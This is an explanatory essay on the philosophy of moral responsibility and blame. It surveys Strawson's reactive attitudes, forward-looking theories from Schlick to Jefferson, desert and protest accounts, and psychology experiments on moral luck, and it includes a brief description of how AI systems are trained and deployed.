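# Moral responsibility and blame for AI systems and for humans

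## What is blame, and who is a fit target for it?

Blame is a negative response to someone for a wrong they did. People may keep it to themselves as resentment, voice it as a reproach, or stop treating the wrongdoer as they did before. A person is blameworthy when such a response would be fitting or deserved, even if nobody ever blames them. The theory of moral responsibility is about what relation people must have to their own conduct before others may properly hold it against them. For a long time, most of this work was part of the debate about free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers have recently turned to questions about responsibility that matter regardless of how that debate is resolved, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use their answers.

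Suppose a house has a hole in its front wall, and the repair costs the same in each of three cases. In the first, a storm blew a tree through the wall. In the second, a toddler alone in a parked car released the handbrake, and the car rolled down the drive into the wall. In the third, a driver reading a message on his phone left the road and hit the wall.

The storm, the toddler and the driver each caused the damage, so the owner can say that any of them was "to blame" in the causal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that wrecks a harbour and a cat that knocks over a vase. Most philosophers set this sense aside because they want to understand the kind of blame that a person gives up in forgiving. The owner can forgive the driver and still believe, correctly, that the driver made the hole, but there is no such blame to give up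 in the storm's case. Chislenko, in *Blame as Attention*, thinks the two senses are closer than this suggests, because he takes blame to be attention to something as a source of badness, which covers faulty brakes as well as people.

Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm. The toddler and the driver both caused the hole, but only the driver is morally responsible for it. In the toddler's case, the owner will probably blame whoever left her alone in the car, even though that adult never touched the handbrake. Legal liability differs from both causation and moral responsibility. It depends on whether a legal system can make someone pay or punish them, and it often follows moral fault but doesn't have to. Under a rule of negligence, the driver pays because he failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person pays for certain harms however careful they were, so someone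 can owe money without deserving blame. A man who breaks a promise to a friend may deserve blame but owe nothing in law.

"Responsibility" here means eligibility for praise or blame for a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this sense from responsibility as a duty, as when a lawyer has responsibilities to a client, and as a virtue, as when a parent praises a responsible child.

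### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew, or could have known, what they were doing.

On the most obvious account, a person controls an act if they could have done otherwise. Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, seems to rule this out. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and from events before we were born, neither of which is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists, who think responsibility can survive determinism, long answered that "could have done otherwise" only means "would have done otherwise, had they chosen to". But this test counts a man with an overwhelming compulsion to wash his hands as free, because he would have stopped if he had chosen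 to, even though the compulsion kept him from choosing to stop.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the requirement that a responsible person could have done otherwise. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something, and Black, who wants him to do it, will interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it, yet he seems fully responsible. Critics ask how Black could be sure in advance what Jones would do. If some prior sign guarantees Jones's choice, the example assumes determinism, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If no sign guarantees it, Jones may have had an alternative after all. The dispute continues, but the example shifted attention from what people could have done to what produced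 their conduct, and in particular to whether they can recognise reasons and act on them, a capacity philosophers call reasons-responsiveness.

Blame can depend on what a person knew. Someone flips a light switch and sets off an explosion. They caused it and moved their hand freely, but had no reason to expect anything except light. Philosophers who treat knowledge as a separate condition for blame generally require the agent to have some awareness of the act, its likely consequences, its moral significance and the alternatives. Others think this awareness is already part of having control.

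The toddler has a little control, in that she pulled the lever because she wanted to. But she did not know what a handbrake does, and even if she had, she could not have weighed the damage to the neighbour's wall against her wish to pull it. The driver is a harder case because he was not thinking about the wall either. Unlike the person at the light switch, though, he had every reason to expect trouble from reading while driving. The knowledge condition therefore cannot require that the wrongdoer foresaw the harm, or negligence would never be blameworthy. Philosophers disagree about when else people can be blamed for wrongs they did not recognise. One contested case is the person who absorbed bad values from the surrounding culture, through no fault of their own, and acts on them in good conscience.

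### Excuses and exemptions

A person who did harm can escape blame in two ways, now called excuse and exemption. The classic account of them is *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. The names come from Gary Watson.

An excuse removes blame for one act. Strawson's examples include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way". If the driver's brakes had failed without warning, the owner would stop resenting him for the wall but would still expect ordinary consideration from him in everything else. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, compares two cases on flights. In the first, turbulence tips a neighbour's coffee over a passenger called Liana. In the second, the air is smooth, and the neighbour catches her eye, smirks and pours the coffee over her. Liana is equally wet in both cases, but only the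 pouring shows that the neighbour had no regard for her.

Tollon also discusses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but people expect him to feel remorse, go to the family and perhaps apologise. An excuse removes blame without making the person a mere cause of harm, as a storm is.

An exemption concerns the agent rather than the act. An exempt agent is not the kind of being others can blame, at least for now. Strawson's cases include small children, people with a delusional picture of the world, and people who wholly lack a moral sense. He also mentions milder pleas, such as "He wasn't himself", for someone under great strain or acting on a hypnotist's suggestion. These exempt the person only while the condition lasts. The toddler is exempt whether or not she meant to hit the wall, because the owner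 cannot reasonably demand better of her.

Exemption from blame comes in degrees. Strawson observes that parents cannot treat a young child purely as a responsible person or purely as something to manage, because the child is still becoming a responsible person. They scold before the child can fully understand scolding, and over the years the scolding gradually becomes real blame.

### Treating someone as a participant or as a problem

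This division rests on Strawson's view that blame responds to what people think and intend towards one another, which matters a great deal to us. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment is one of what Strawson calls the reactive attitudes, along with gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings, indignation (resentment on someone else's behalf) and guilt (which people direct at themselves). All of them rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill, and Strawson says that being prone to these attitudes is the same thing as making that demand.

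Resenting someone or feeling grateful to them means treating them as a participant in a relationship. Strawson contrasts this with the objective attitude, in which you see a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. You can fight or even negotiate with someone you see this way, but you cannot really quarrel or reason with them. Most people take this attitude towards someone in a psychotic episode. They can also take it for a while towards a normal colleague, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of involvement, but Strawson doubts that anyone could keep it up towards everybody.

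Strawson answers the worry about determinism by looking at why we drop resentment. We do so when we learn that someone was ignorant, deluded or very young. Determinism, if true, would not show that everyone is any of these things, so it gives us none of our usual reasons to drop resentment. Paul Russell replied that determinism might still show that normal adults lack a capacity that matters for responsibility, however normal that lack may be. I find it hard to see how Strawson's argument rules this out, since it relies only on the grounds people already accept.

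Another objection is to one reading of Strawson, on which the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and being responsible just means being someone the practice covers. On that reading, a village that resented its toddlers would be making no mistake, which is hard to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace answers that facts about responsibility do depend on the practice, but that the practice includes a commitment to fairness. The villagers demand something toddlers cannot give, which is unfair by the standards of blaming itself.

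### Three senses of responsibility

Philosophers have come to think that "responsible" refers to several relations between a person and an act, and that a person can have one of these relations without the others.

Attributability means that the conduct expresses who the person is. The usual example is Susan Wolf's story of JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be the same sort of ruler. He tortures his subjects, wants to torture them, and is glad to have that desire. His cruelty expresses who he is in a way that an act under hypnosis would not.

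Holding someone accountable also involves making a demand of them and being ready to respond negatively if they flout it. The owner of the house holds the driver accountable when she reproaches him and expects an apology. Because this exposes the driver to unwelcome treatment, accountability raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold JoJo accountable, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, disagree. They think JoJo's victims are justified in blaming him as long as the cruelty really is his.

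Answerability is being open to a demand for one's reasons. Suppose a member of a hiring panel votes against the strongest candidate. Her colleagues can ask why she ranked the candidates as she did, and she owes them an answer, even if the answer is good and nobody blames her. David Shoemaker added this sense to the other two. In his scheme, answerability concerns a person's judgments about what is worth doing, attributability concerns character, and accountability concerns regard for others. But according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use "answerability" for something closer to attributability.

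### Being blameworthy and being worth blaming

People can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. A bank robber may see that his partner's plan is wicked and admire her for it. Hanna Pickard has pointed out that people also go on blaming someone who they know did nothing to deserve it. Philosophers therefore ask what blame adds to the judgment. Wallace says it adds an emotion such as resentment. Scanlon says it adds a change in the relationship, as when a betrayed friend stops confiding. Others say it adds protest. They disagree about cases like Nero, whom people today can condemn for burning Rome without feeling much. George Sher counts that as blame, while Wallace would call it only a judgment of blameworthiness.

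On one popular view, someone is blameworthy because resentment toward them would be fitting, much as fear of something dangerous is fitting. Who is blameworthy then depends on what thoughts resentment contains. If it contains only the thought that a person showed ill will, JoJo is clearly a fit target. Some philosophers think it contains a further thought, which leaves fewer fit targets. Gideon Rosen thinks this is that the person deserves to suffer for the act, and Strabbing thinks it is that the person could have shown better will.

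Whether blaming someone does any good is a separate question. Tollon notes that parents punish a small child to help the child develop, not because the child deserves it. The punishment is useful even though the child is not blameworthy. Nero is blameworthy, but no reproach will improve him now. The same could be true of the driver, if he already feels so guilty that a reproach would only hurt him. Strawson never denied that blame regulates behaviour, and he thought people may have good reason to drop a practice of blaming that turns out not to work. He objected to treating blame's usefulness as the whole basis for it. That objection still divides forward-looking accounts, which justify blame by its effects on later conduct, from desert-based accounts, which justify it by what the wrongdoer deserves for a past act.

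### AI systems in training and in use

A chatbot or similar AI system runs on a model, whose response to an input depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's responses closer to what the developer wants. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the system. A user who scolds a chatbot adds words to the text from which it produces its next reply but does not change the weights, although the developer may later use such conversations in a new round of training. Some AI systems only answer questions, while an AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools such as an email account or a web browser. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group.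 It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour without her approving each one. She is its user, the person who gives it instructions. The developer built and trained it, and a deployer, which may be the same company or another, offers it for this purpose.

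## Is blame justified by what it teaches?

The driver who hit the wall while reading a message will probably keep his phone in his pocket after the owner of the house shouts at him. On the simplest forward-looking account, this effect is what justifies blaming him, and a responsible person is just someone whose later behavior blame can change in this way. Penalties in training also change how a model behaves later, so if the account is right, an AI system would need little more to be a candidate for blame.

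### Schlick and Smart

Moritz Schlick was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists between the wars who thought that many old philosophical problems, which for Schlick included free will, came from careless language. In "When Is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he argued that philosophers had confused laws passed by a parliament, which compel people because the state threatens anyone who would rather disobey, with laws of nature, which only describe what always happens. As Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will*, nobody thinks that celestial mechanics compels the planets to move, and Schlick thought the laws of psychology were no more coercive. A choice can have causes without anyone having forced it. For Schlick, freedom is the absence of compulsion, and people have it whenever they can do what they want.

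He then had to show that responsibility needs no other freedom. Punishment, he wrote, is "an educative measure". It gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and gives other people a motive not to copy it. He thought revenge had no place in a civilised society. On his view, asking who is responsible for an act therefore means asking whom to punish to produce these effects. The responsible person is the one in whom the motives for the act came together, because a new motive could make a difference there. Responsibility doesn't go to whoever started the chain of causes. A great-grandparent may have passed on vicious tendencies, but nobody can measure that contribution, and the great-grandparent is usually out of reach. Schlick never defined responsibility formally, but his critic C. A. Campbell put the theory into a definition in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (1951). It holds that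 a man is morally responsible for an act if reward and punishment can improve the motives that led him to it.

The theory neatly explains some familiar excuses. If a robber holds a gun to a cashier's head and she opens the till, society should blame the robber, because his motives need correction and her ordinary motives do not. On Schlick's view, severe mental illness exempts people because promises and threats would not change their conduct. Strawson later described the general pattern using the "optimist", his name for someone who defends blame by its good effects. The optimist holds that compulsion and insanity rule out blame because blame regulates behaviour well only where they are absent.

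Schlick also thought that responsibility would make no sense without causation. Sanctions work by supplying motives, and if choices had no causes, no motive that a parent or judge supplied could influence them. Karl Popper found it absurd to suppose that nothing lies between determinism and pure chance, and Bonicalzi notes that philosophers now often allow for causes that make a choice more likely without fixing it. Such causes are not much of a problem for the forward-looking account, which only requires that sanctions tend to change what people do.

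The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart reached a similar view in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), using the example of two schoolboys who neglect their work. Tommy is so stupid that threats and promises make no difference to him, while the other boy is merely lazy. Whether the lazy boy does his homework may depend entirely on his environment, but a threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment. Even for a convinced determinist, then, there is a practical point in calling him responsible that is missing in Tommy's case. In *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, Jefferson (2019) summarises Smart as claiming that people are justified in holding someone responsible, and in praising or blaming them, if this improves that person's behaviour. Smart was prepared to give up any feelings he thought depended on belief in an uncaused free will.

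### Dogs, the dead and the innocent

Campbell tested Schlick's theory against the way people ordinarily talk about responsibility, as Schlick himself had proposed. In his example, a dog runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well improve its motives the next time there are chops on the table, so on Schlick's theory the dog should be morally responsible, but hardly anyone thinks it is. The same goes for a baby who learns not to pull hair.

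Campbell thought people don't blame the dog because they believe it could not help it. They see its theft as the result of earlier causes, but believe humans have "contra-causal" freedom, a power to make choices that earlier causes do not settle. His counterexample does not depend on this explanation, however. A determinist can say that the dog is not a fit target for blame because it has no idea why taking the chops was wrong.

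The dead raise the opposite problem, since people blame them but can no longer teach them anything. Historians hold kings responsible for wars that ended centuries ago. Bonicalzi defends Schlick by saying he cared whether a sanction could in theory influence the person's motives. She compares this to the Vienna Circle's view that a statement has meaning if someone could in principle verify it, even if nobody can today. Campbell had considered this reply and did not think Schlick could use it, because on Schlick's theory responsibility matters only as a way to control future conduct. Schlick had, after all, dismissed the great-grandparent partly because sanctions could no longer have any effect there. If he withdrew that remark, the dead king would be responsible because of a capacity he had when he acted, and the usefulness of blaming him would no longer be part of the explanation.

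A living person can also be past reform. Imagine a torturer so settled in his cruelty that no penalty or reproach would change him. If responsibility depends on whether sanctions can improve him, he is not responsible, because his cruelty is so settled. Schlick could point to the other purpose of punishment, which is to deter would-be torturers. But if effects on other people count, they may also favour punishing someone who did nothing. Suppose the police cannot find the driver who hit the wall, and people using phones at the wheel are killing others in the same town. Convicting an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty might deter them just as well. A defender of the theory can answer that such frauds tend to come out and ruin trust in the courts. That is true, but it makes the man's innocence matter only because someone might discover it. Schlick would probably answer that the motive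 for the act was never in this man. But that is a fact about the past, and the theory was supposed to explain why such facts matter.

Schlick's explanation of excuses is also less secure than it looked. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised a similar explanation by Jeremy Bentham. If threats cannot move the insane, then threatening them is useless, but punishing them might still discourage sane people from pretending to be mad. Similarly, a severe enough penalty for opening tills might persuade some cashiers to refuse. Perhaps the misery this would cause always outweighs the gain, but people excuse the cashier without working that out.

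Campbell gave two further cases. In one, people make allowances for a criminal who had a terrible childhood, and may say he deserves pity more than blame. Yet there is no reason to think his motives are harder to change than anyone else's, so on Schlick's theory his childhood should make no difference. In the other, a sincere but muddle-headed man makes great sacrifices to do what he believes is his duty, and endangers the public by doing it. Others might feel entitled to pressure him to stop, even while admiring his sacrifice. This pressure would be punishment in Schlick's sense, but it would not imply that he was blameworthy.

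These cases show that Schlick was wrong about what people mean by "responsible". Smart could accept this and say that people should mean something else. Jefferson points out that most theories of responsibility require some changes in ordinary thinking. But their defenders have to show that the changes are improvements, and counting dogs as responsible has no obvious benefit.

### The wrong kind of reason

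If blame improved exactly those people who were blameworthy, the counterexamples would disappear, but Strawson would still object. He imagined a "pessimist" asking the optimist why freedom from compulsion should justify blaming anyone. The optimist can answer only that blame regulates behaviour effectively. Strawson thought this was "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as people understand it.

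If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence of rain. Similarly, a friend might tell Liana, the passenger whose neighbour's coffee lands on her during turbulence, that resenting the man would make him hold his cups more carefully in future. This could give her a reason to wish she resented him, or to pretend to, but it would not mean that he had wronged her. Resentment would be fitting if he had poured the coffee on purpose.

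Jonathan Bennett argued that asking what treatment of a person would produce the best results already means taking Strawson's objective attitude towards them. R. Jay Wallace objected to what he called the "economy of threats" in theories like Schlick's. If you resent a friend's disloyalty for years and never mention it, you blame the friend without imposing any sanction or planning to improve anyone.

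### Justifying the practice instead of the single act

A forward-looking theorist can reply that Strawson's objection confuses why we blame a particular person with why we have a practice of blame. A referee should award a penalty because a defender handled the ball, not because the crowd would enjoy a closer match. But the rule against handling the ball can be justified on the grounds that it makes the game better.

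Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, justifies the practice of praise and blame as a whole by its tendency to make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. He calls this the agency cultivation model. Whether a particular person is blameworthy depends instead on the norms of the practice, which concern what the person did and what they were capable of at the time. The person who blames need not be thinking about improvement. Vargas accepts that some expressions of indignation influence nobody, but he thinks they still have a place because the prevalence of such attitudes contributes "to the efficacy and stability of the responsibility system over time".

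Vargas also gives a separate account of which agents are responsible. They must be able to detect and respond to moral considerations in the circumstances they are in, which excludes the dog. The torturer whom nobody can reform may still be responsible, since the question is whether he could respond to moral considerations when he acted. Blaming the innocent man is unjustified as long as the norms forbid blaming people for what they did not do, and a practice without that norm would be unlikely to teach anyone to act well. Vargas does not claim to preserve everything people believe about free will and responsibility, and he thinks no theory could.

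If benefits justify the practice of blame but a capacity determines who is responsible, nothing guarantees that the two will pick out the same people. Blaming someone who lacks the capacity might do the community good. Jefferson reports that Victoria McGeer pressed this worry against Vargas. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?*, a critique of the agency cultivation model, goes further and argues that the model is much closer to the old theory than it seems, and so has all of its defects. But Vargas has at least one clear advantage over Schlick, because he wants people to understand and care about moral reasons, whereas Schlick wanted better behaviour, which even a dog can provide.

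In *The Smart theory of moral responsibility and desert* (2003), Richard Arneson revised Smart's theory to meet many of the standard criticisms. Smart had wanted to drop feelings that depended on a false belief in free will. Arneson replied that resentment and guilt might be worth keeping for the good they do, even if Smart was right that they contain a mistake. This makes the theory fit human life better, but people who accept it would have to keep feeling something they believe is partly mistaken.

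McGeer argues that blame helps to create the sensitivity to reasons that it presupposes. She rejects Smart's view of blame as a crude deterrent. She and Philip Pettit argue that people become and stay responsive to reasons partly because they know that others will judge what they do. For example, if the driver's phone buzzes again a month after the accident, he may picture the owner asking him what he was thinking, realise that he would have no answer, and leave the phone alone. By reproaching him, the owner treated him as someone who could respond to the danger he posed to others, and remembering the reproach helps him to be such a person.

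This also explains why parents scold children a little ahead of their understanding. It raises a puzzle about how the process starts, since the child does not yet have the sensitivity to reasons that blame is supposed to presuppose. McGeer can answer that this sensitivity comes in levels, so each round of blame relies on a little of it and produces a little more. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), McGeer also claims Strawson's support, reading him as justifying blame indirectly by its effects. Jefferson calls this reading controversial. Other interpreters think Strawson's main point was that human beings could not give up resentment, whatever its effects.

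### Making the capacity to learn the test

Jefferson wants to close the gap in Vargas's theory. She agrees that the effects of the whole practice of holding people responsible justify it, but she also defines a responsible agent as someone who can develop and maintain their moral agency through others holding them responsible. In her view, we still judge an act by looking back at what the person did and whether they showed ill will, and we consider consequences when deciding how to respond.

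The test is whether someone can generally learn from blame. A man who learns nothing from a particular critic because he doesn't respect her is still responsible if he can learn from other people's blame. Dogs fail the test, because we want only to change their behaviour and do not expect them to understand why it was wrong. With children, Jefferson thinks responsibility comes in degrees. When Jane kicks Jimmy, she is partly responsible, and an adult treats her that way by telling her it was wrong, asking how she would feel, and perhaps taking away her half hour of computer games. With a one-year-old who hits a playmate, the adult just moves the hand away and says "no".

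Jefferson bases responsibility on whether someone can respond to moral reasons, not on how much blame changes them. If the effect of blame were the measure, children would be more responsible than adults, because they are easier to influence. Her view departs greatly from Schlick's, and it means that the capacity to learn from consequences is not enough for responsibility.

Jefferson still considers a wrongdoer's openness to influence necessary for moral responsibility, which leads to her most disputed conclusions. Some philosophers think that psychopaths cannot grasp moral demands at all. Jefferson is not sure that the evidence supports this, but she says that if it is true of someone, that person is to that extent not morally responsible. In her view, other people can call his acts cruel and threaten him with penalties, but they cannot sensibly expect him to see that he did wrong. Vargas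 disagrees that openness to influence should settle the matter, and many people would say that the psychopath's ill will is enough for him to deserve blame.

A reviewer gave Jefferson the harder case of a very wise but imperfect person who can develop no further. It seems odd that such a person could do wrong and be beyond blame. Jefferson doubts that anyone like this exists. If the person could have avoided the wrong, they still had wisdom or self-control to gain, and blame could help them gain it. If the situation was so demanding that even the wisest would fail, its difficulty excuses them. Jefferson's reply is a reasonable guess about human psychology, but it doesn't settle whether, in principle, someone who does what they fully understand to be wrong could escape blame because they can't improve.

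She accepts the awkward result that a dead tyrant, though blameworthy while he lived, does not literally deserve blame now. We may still condemn him, which can encourage living people who care about their reputations to behave well.

Blaming people who are not responsible might still benefit others. Blaming Smart's Tommy, for example, might warn the rest of the class. Jefferson's definition does not make Tommy a responsible agent, but this benefit might seem to justify treating him as one. Jefferson admits that she cannot fully resolve this, but she answers that in practice blaming someone who cannot respond does not benefit other people's moral agency. That seems likely enough in Tommy's case, where the class may mainly learn that the teacher is unfair. But it depends on the facts, and even one case in which others did benefit would bring the problem back.

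Blame may work less well once people accept any of these repairs, a problem Queloz calls the "alienation effect". Suppose a woman reproaches her brother for lying to their mother. Her reproach may affect him because it directs his attention to the lie and what was wrong with it. If they both come to think that the reproach is justified by the improvement it will bring about in him, the lie itself carries less weight as a reason, and the reproach may stop working. Jefferson replies that people do better not to think about the purpose of blame while they are blaming, and that whether this produces better results is an empirical question. Queloz prefers to use blame's effects to explain why people have the practice, and to leave the justification of blame to the moral reasons themselves.

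### What a wrongdoer deserves

Suppose a dying man tells a former colleague, in private, that he framed him for a theft that put him in prison for twenty years. The man isn't sorry, and with an hour to live, he won't have another chance to frame anyone. Almost nobody would tell the colleague that his resentment was out of place. A desert-based account explains why. The man knowingly did a serious wrong, and he deserves blame for it whether or not blame does any good.

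Defenders of desert need not be vengeful, since they can hold that wrongdoers deserve only to be reproached and to feel guilty, in proportion to what they did. They have a simple explanation of why it is wrong to blame an innocent person, and they can object that forward-looking theorists fail to take wrongdoers seriously as people who made their own decisions.

Those who justify blame by desert have to explain where desert comes from. Weinreb's *Desert, Punishment, and Criminal Responsibility* describes this burden for retributivists, who hold that only desert can justify punishment. They have to explain how a person comes to deserve punishment and how much of it. Critics also ask why desert should justify deliberately causing pain when no good will come of it. The burden is lighter for blame, which usually hurts less than prison, but it still applies because something that could not hurt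 at all would hardly count as a reproach.

Derk Pereboom thinks nobody can meet this burden. He argues against what he calls basic desert, the idea that someone can deserve blame simply because they did wrong and knew it, not because blame would do good or people have agreed on a rule. If causes beyond our control determine what we do, he argues, we have no more control in the relevant sense than someone others have secretly manipulated. If chance plays a part, we don't control the chance either. We might have the right sort of control if we could start new chains of causes ourselves, without anything determining that we do. Pereboom finds this idea coherent but thinks our best physical theories give us good reason to doubt it. On his view, even the man on his deathbed does not deserve blame in the basic sense.

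Pereboom thinks people can still confront wrongdoers to protect others, repair relationships and help the wrongdoer become better. Bonicalzi places him and Gregg Caruso among those who defend punishment on similar grounds, including the safety of society and the offender's return to it. Pereboom's view resembles Schlick's, but they disagree about what people ordinarily mean by responsibility. Schlick thought the forward-looking notion was all that people had ever sensibly meant. Pereboom thinks people also mean that wrongdoers deserve to suffer blame, and that people are wrong about this.

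Pereboom's opponents may reply that he sets the standard of control too high. In their view, the man on his deathbed did not need to be the uncaused origin of his choice if he understood what he was doing to his colleague and could have responded to that as a reason. The disagreement over Pereboom's argument is mostly about whether this kind of control is enough.

### Blame as protest

Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert offer a different explanation of why the colleague's resentment is fitting. The man who framed the colleague acted as though the colleague's freedom did not matter, and blaming him is a way of protesting against this. Smith thinks that people who blame also seek acknowledgement of the wrong, from the wrongdoer or from others in the moral community. The protest can be worth making even when nothing will change the wrongdoer's mind, just as people sign petitions that they know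 a government will ignore.

Talbert uses this idea to defend blaming people who cannot see that they are doing wrong. On his view, the victims of JoJo, the dictator's son, may resent him because he can understand that they suffer and treats their suffering as unimportant. Talbert thinks that judgement is enough to make JoJo a fit target for blame, whether or not he could have reached a better one.

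Susan Wolf worried that this might be unfair to JoJo. A protest theorist can answer that blame need not demand improvement from the wrongdoer. Someone who protests may be standing up for herself or addressing bystanders. This answer has some force, but it makes blaming a person less different from condemning him to others than one might expect.

### What each theory requires of a candidate

The theories can be applied to any candidate for blame, human or not. The table below compares them using the dog that steals chops and an adult who understands that his act is wrong but could not be improved by any blame.

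| Theory | What the candidate needs | The dog | The adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlick and Smart | Motives or behaviour that a sanction can improve | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Vargas | The ability to detect and respond to moral considerations in its circumstances | Not responsible | Responsible, if he had that ability |
| Jefferson, with McGeer holding a related view | Moral agency that grows or survives through other people's blame | Not responsible | Not responsible, though Jefferson doubts he exists |
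| Desert-based accounts | Enough control and understanding to deserve blame for the act | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Pereboom, on basic desert | A kind of control that human beings probably lack | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Smith and Talbert | Conduct that expresses a judgement about how much others matter | Not responsible | Responsible |

Only Schlick and Smart would accept a candidate for blame merely because penalties improve its behaviour. For Jefferson, the improvement has to come through moral reasons the candidate can understand. Vargas, Talbert and the defenders of desert would ask what the candidate understood when it acted, or what its conduct showed about its regard for other people, and they do not require that it will improve.

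## Do people in fact blame those who can learn from it?

Schlick thought his theory described what people had always meant by responsibility, and psychologists can test part of that claim. If blame works by teaching, we would expect people to blame only those who have something to learn. But people also blame and punish each other for accidents, and more so when the accident turns out badly.

A research project led by the American psychologist Fiery Cushman, described on the grant-listing website Grantome, uses the example of two drunk drivers who each fall asleep at the wheel. One hits a tree and can expect an expensive ticket and a suspended licence. The other hits and kills a person and can face years in prison, although both behaved identically and only luck made the outcomes differ.

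Philosophers call this moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), it occurs when people can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what they are judging was beyond that person's control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to sound like a contradiction. Most people reject moral luck when asked about it in general terms. But the same people let luck affect their judgments in practice, as Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* reports from a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues. In another case, a woman drives through a pile of leaves. People want little or no punishment for her if there are only sticks in the pile, but a much harsher punishment if children are hiding in it and she runs them over.

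The law can even give the harsher punishment to the person with the milder intention. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, imagine two brothers whose rival has insulted their family. Jon shoots to kill and misses. Matt tries to scare the rival by shooting over his shoulder, but hits him in the heart. In Massachusetts, Jon could expect roughly five to ten years for attempted murder, while Matt would get a mandatory life sentence.

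Some of the puzzle may go away when people think it over. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery had people judge a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, and the vast majority judged them alike. Someone who reads about only one of the agents can't notice that they would judge the same conduct differently if it had turned out differently.

### Accidents as lessons

Cushman proposes that people punish accidents because punishment teaches. If a child accidentally breaks a plate while setting the table, a mild scolding might make her more careful next time. Similarly, a man may not know that his music keeps his neighbour awake until she bangs on the wall, but he can then learn to avoid disturbing her.

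The hypothesis is about why people have the impulse to punish accidents, and it doesn't require them to intend to teach anyone a lesson. People mostly eat because they are hungry, not because they have calculated how much energy they need. Similarly, someone may punish out of plain anger, and people may be prone to such anger because it made others treat them better in the past. Cushman and his collaborators leave open whether evolution, culture or individual experience shaped this tendency.

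If this is right, outcomes should matter more when people decide how much to punish someone than when they judge his character, because judgments of character help people predict conduct and don't have to change it. People should also be more lenient toward someone who had no control over the harm he did, such as a person who drops a plate during a seizure. And penalties for bad outcomes should teach people something.

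In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gave people short stories that separately varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen, and what harm she caused. In one, a student in a sculpture class is welding metal with a partner, whose hand may get burned. Whether people called the act wrong depended mainly on what the student believed and wanted. How much they blamed her, and how much punishment they thought she deserved, depended on both of these and on whether she caused a burn. This difference matters below because most of the later experiments measured punishment, not blame.

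In another of Cushman's stories, a runner tries to kill a rival by putting poppy seeds in his food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them. People gave the runner less punishment if the rival happened to die of something else than if he survived. Cushman's explanation is that a death makes people look for whoever caused it, and they find that the runner did not. But when the rival died, people may have taken the question of how much prison time the runner deserved to mean prison time for the death.

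Children seem to develop the two kinds of judgment at different times. Preschoolers often judge an act by its result and largely ignore what the person meant to do. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013), a study of children aged four to eight, concluded that intentions affect what children call wrong before they affect how much children would punish. This early concern with outcomes fits the idea that punishment has a purpose of its own, but it doesn't show that the purpose is teaching.

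### Two games with dice

Readers of a story about an accident have to guess how much the person who caused it cared. Cushman and colleagues avoided this guesswork in 2009 with a game in which one player's choice of die revealed her intention and the roll determined the outcome.

Player 1 had $10 to divide and chose one of three dice. On the selfish die, four of the six faces gave her all the money, one split it evenly and one gave everything to Player 2. The other two dice were weighted the same way, one towards an even split and the other towards giving everything to Player 2. Player 2 could then raise or lower Player 1's payoff by up to $9, at no cost to himself. The experimenters carried out his decision in only one game in ten, so that Player 1 had little reason to be generous out of fear of punishment. They ran this game and two comparison games with 30 pairs each, 180 people in all.

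Outcomes mattered much more than intentions. On average, Player 2 gave $4.29 less after a selfish outcome than after an even split, but only $1.47 less when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Of the 30 people in Player 2's position, 11 responded to the outcome alone, 14 responded to both outcome and intention, none responded to intention alone, and five gave the full $9 whatever happened.

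Part of this was probably just a wish to even out the money. In one comparison game, Player 1 had no choice of die, and the single die made all three results equally likely. Player 2 still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result. The other $2.12 of the $4.29, about half, appeared only when Player 1 had some control.

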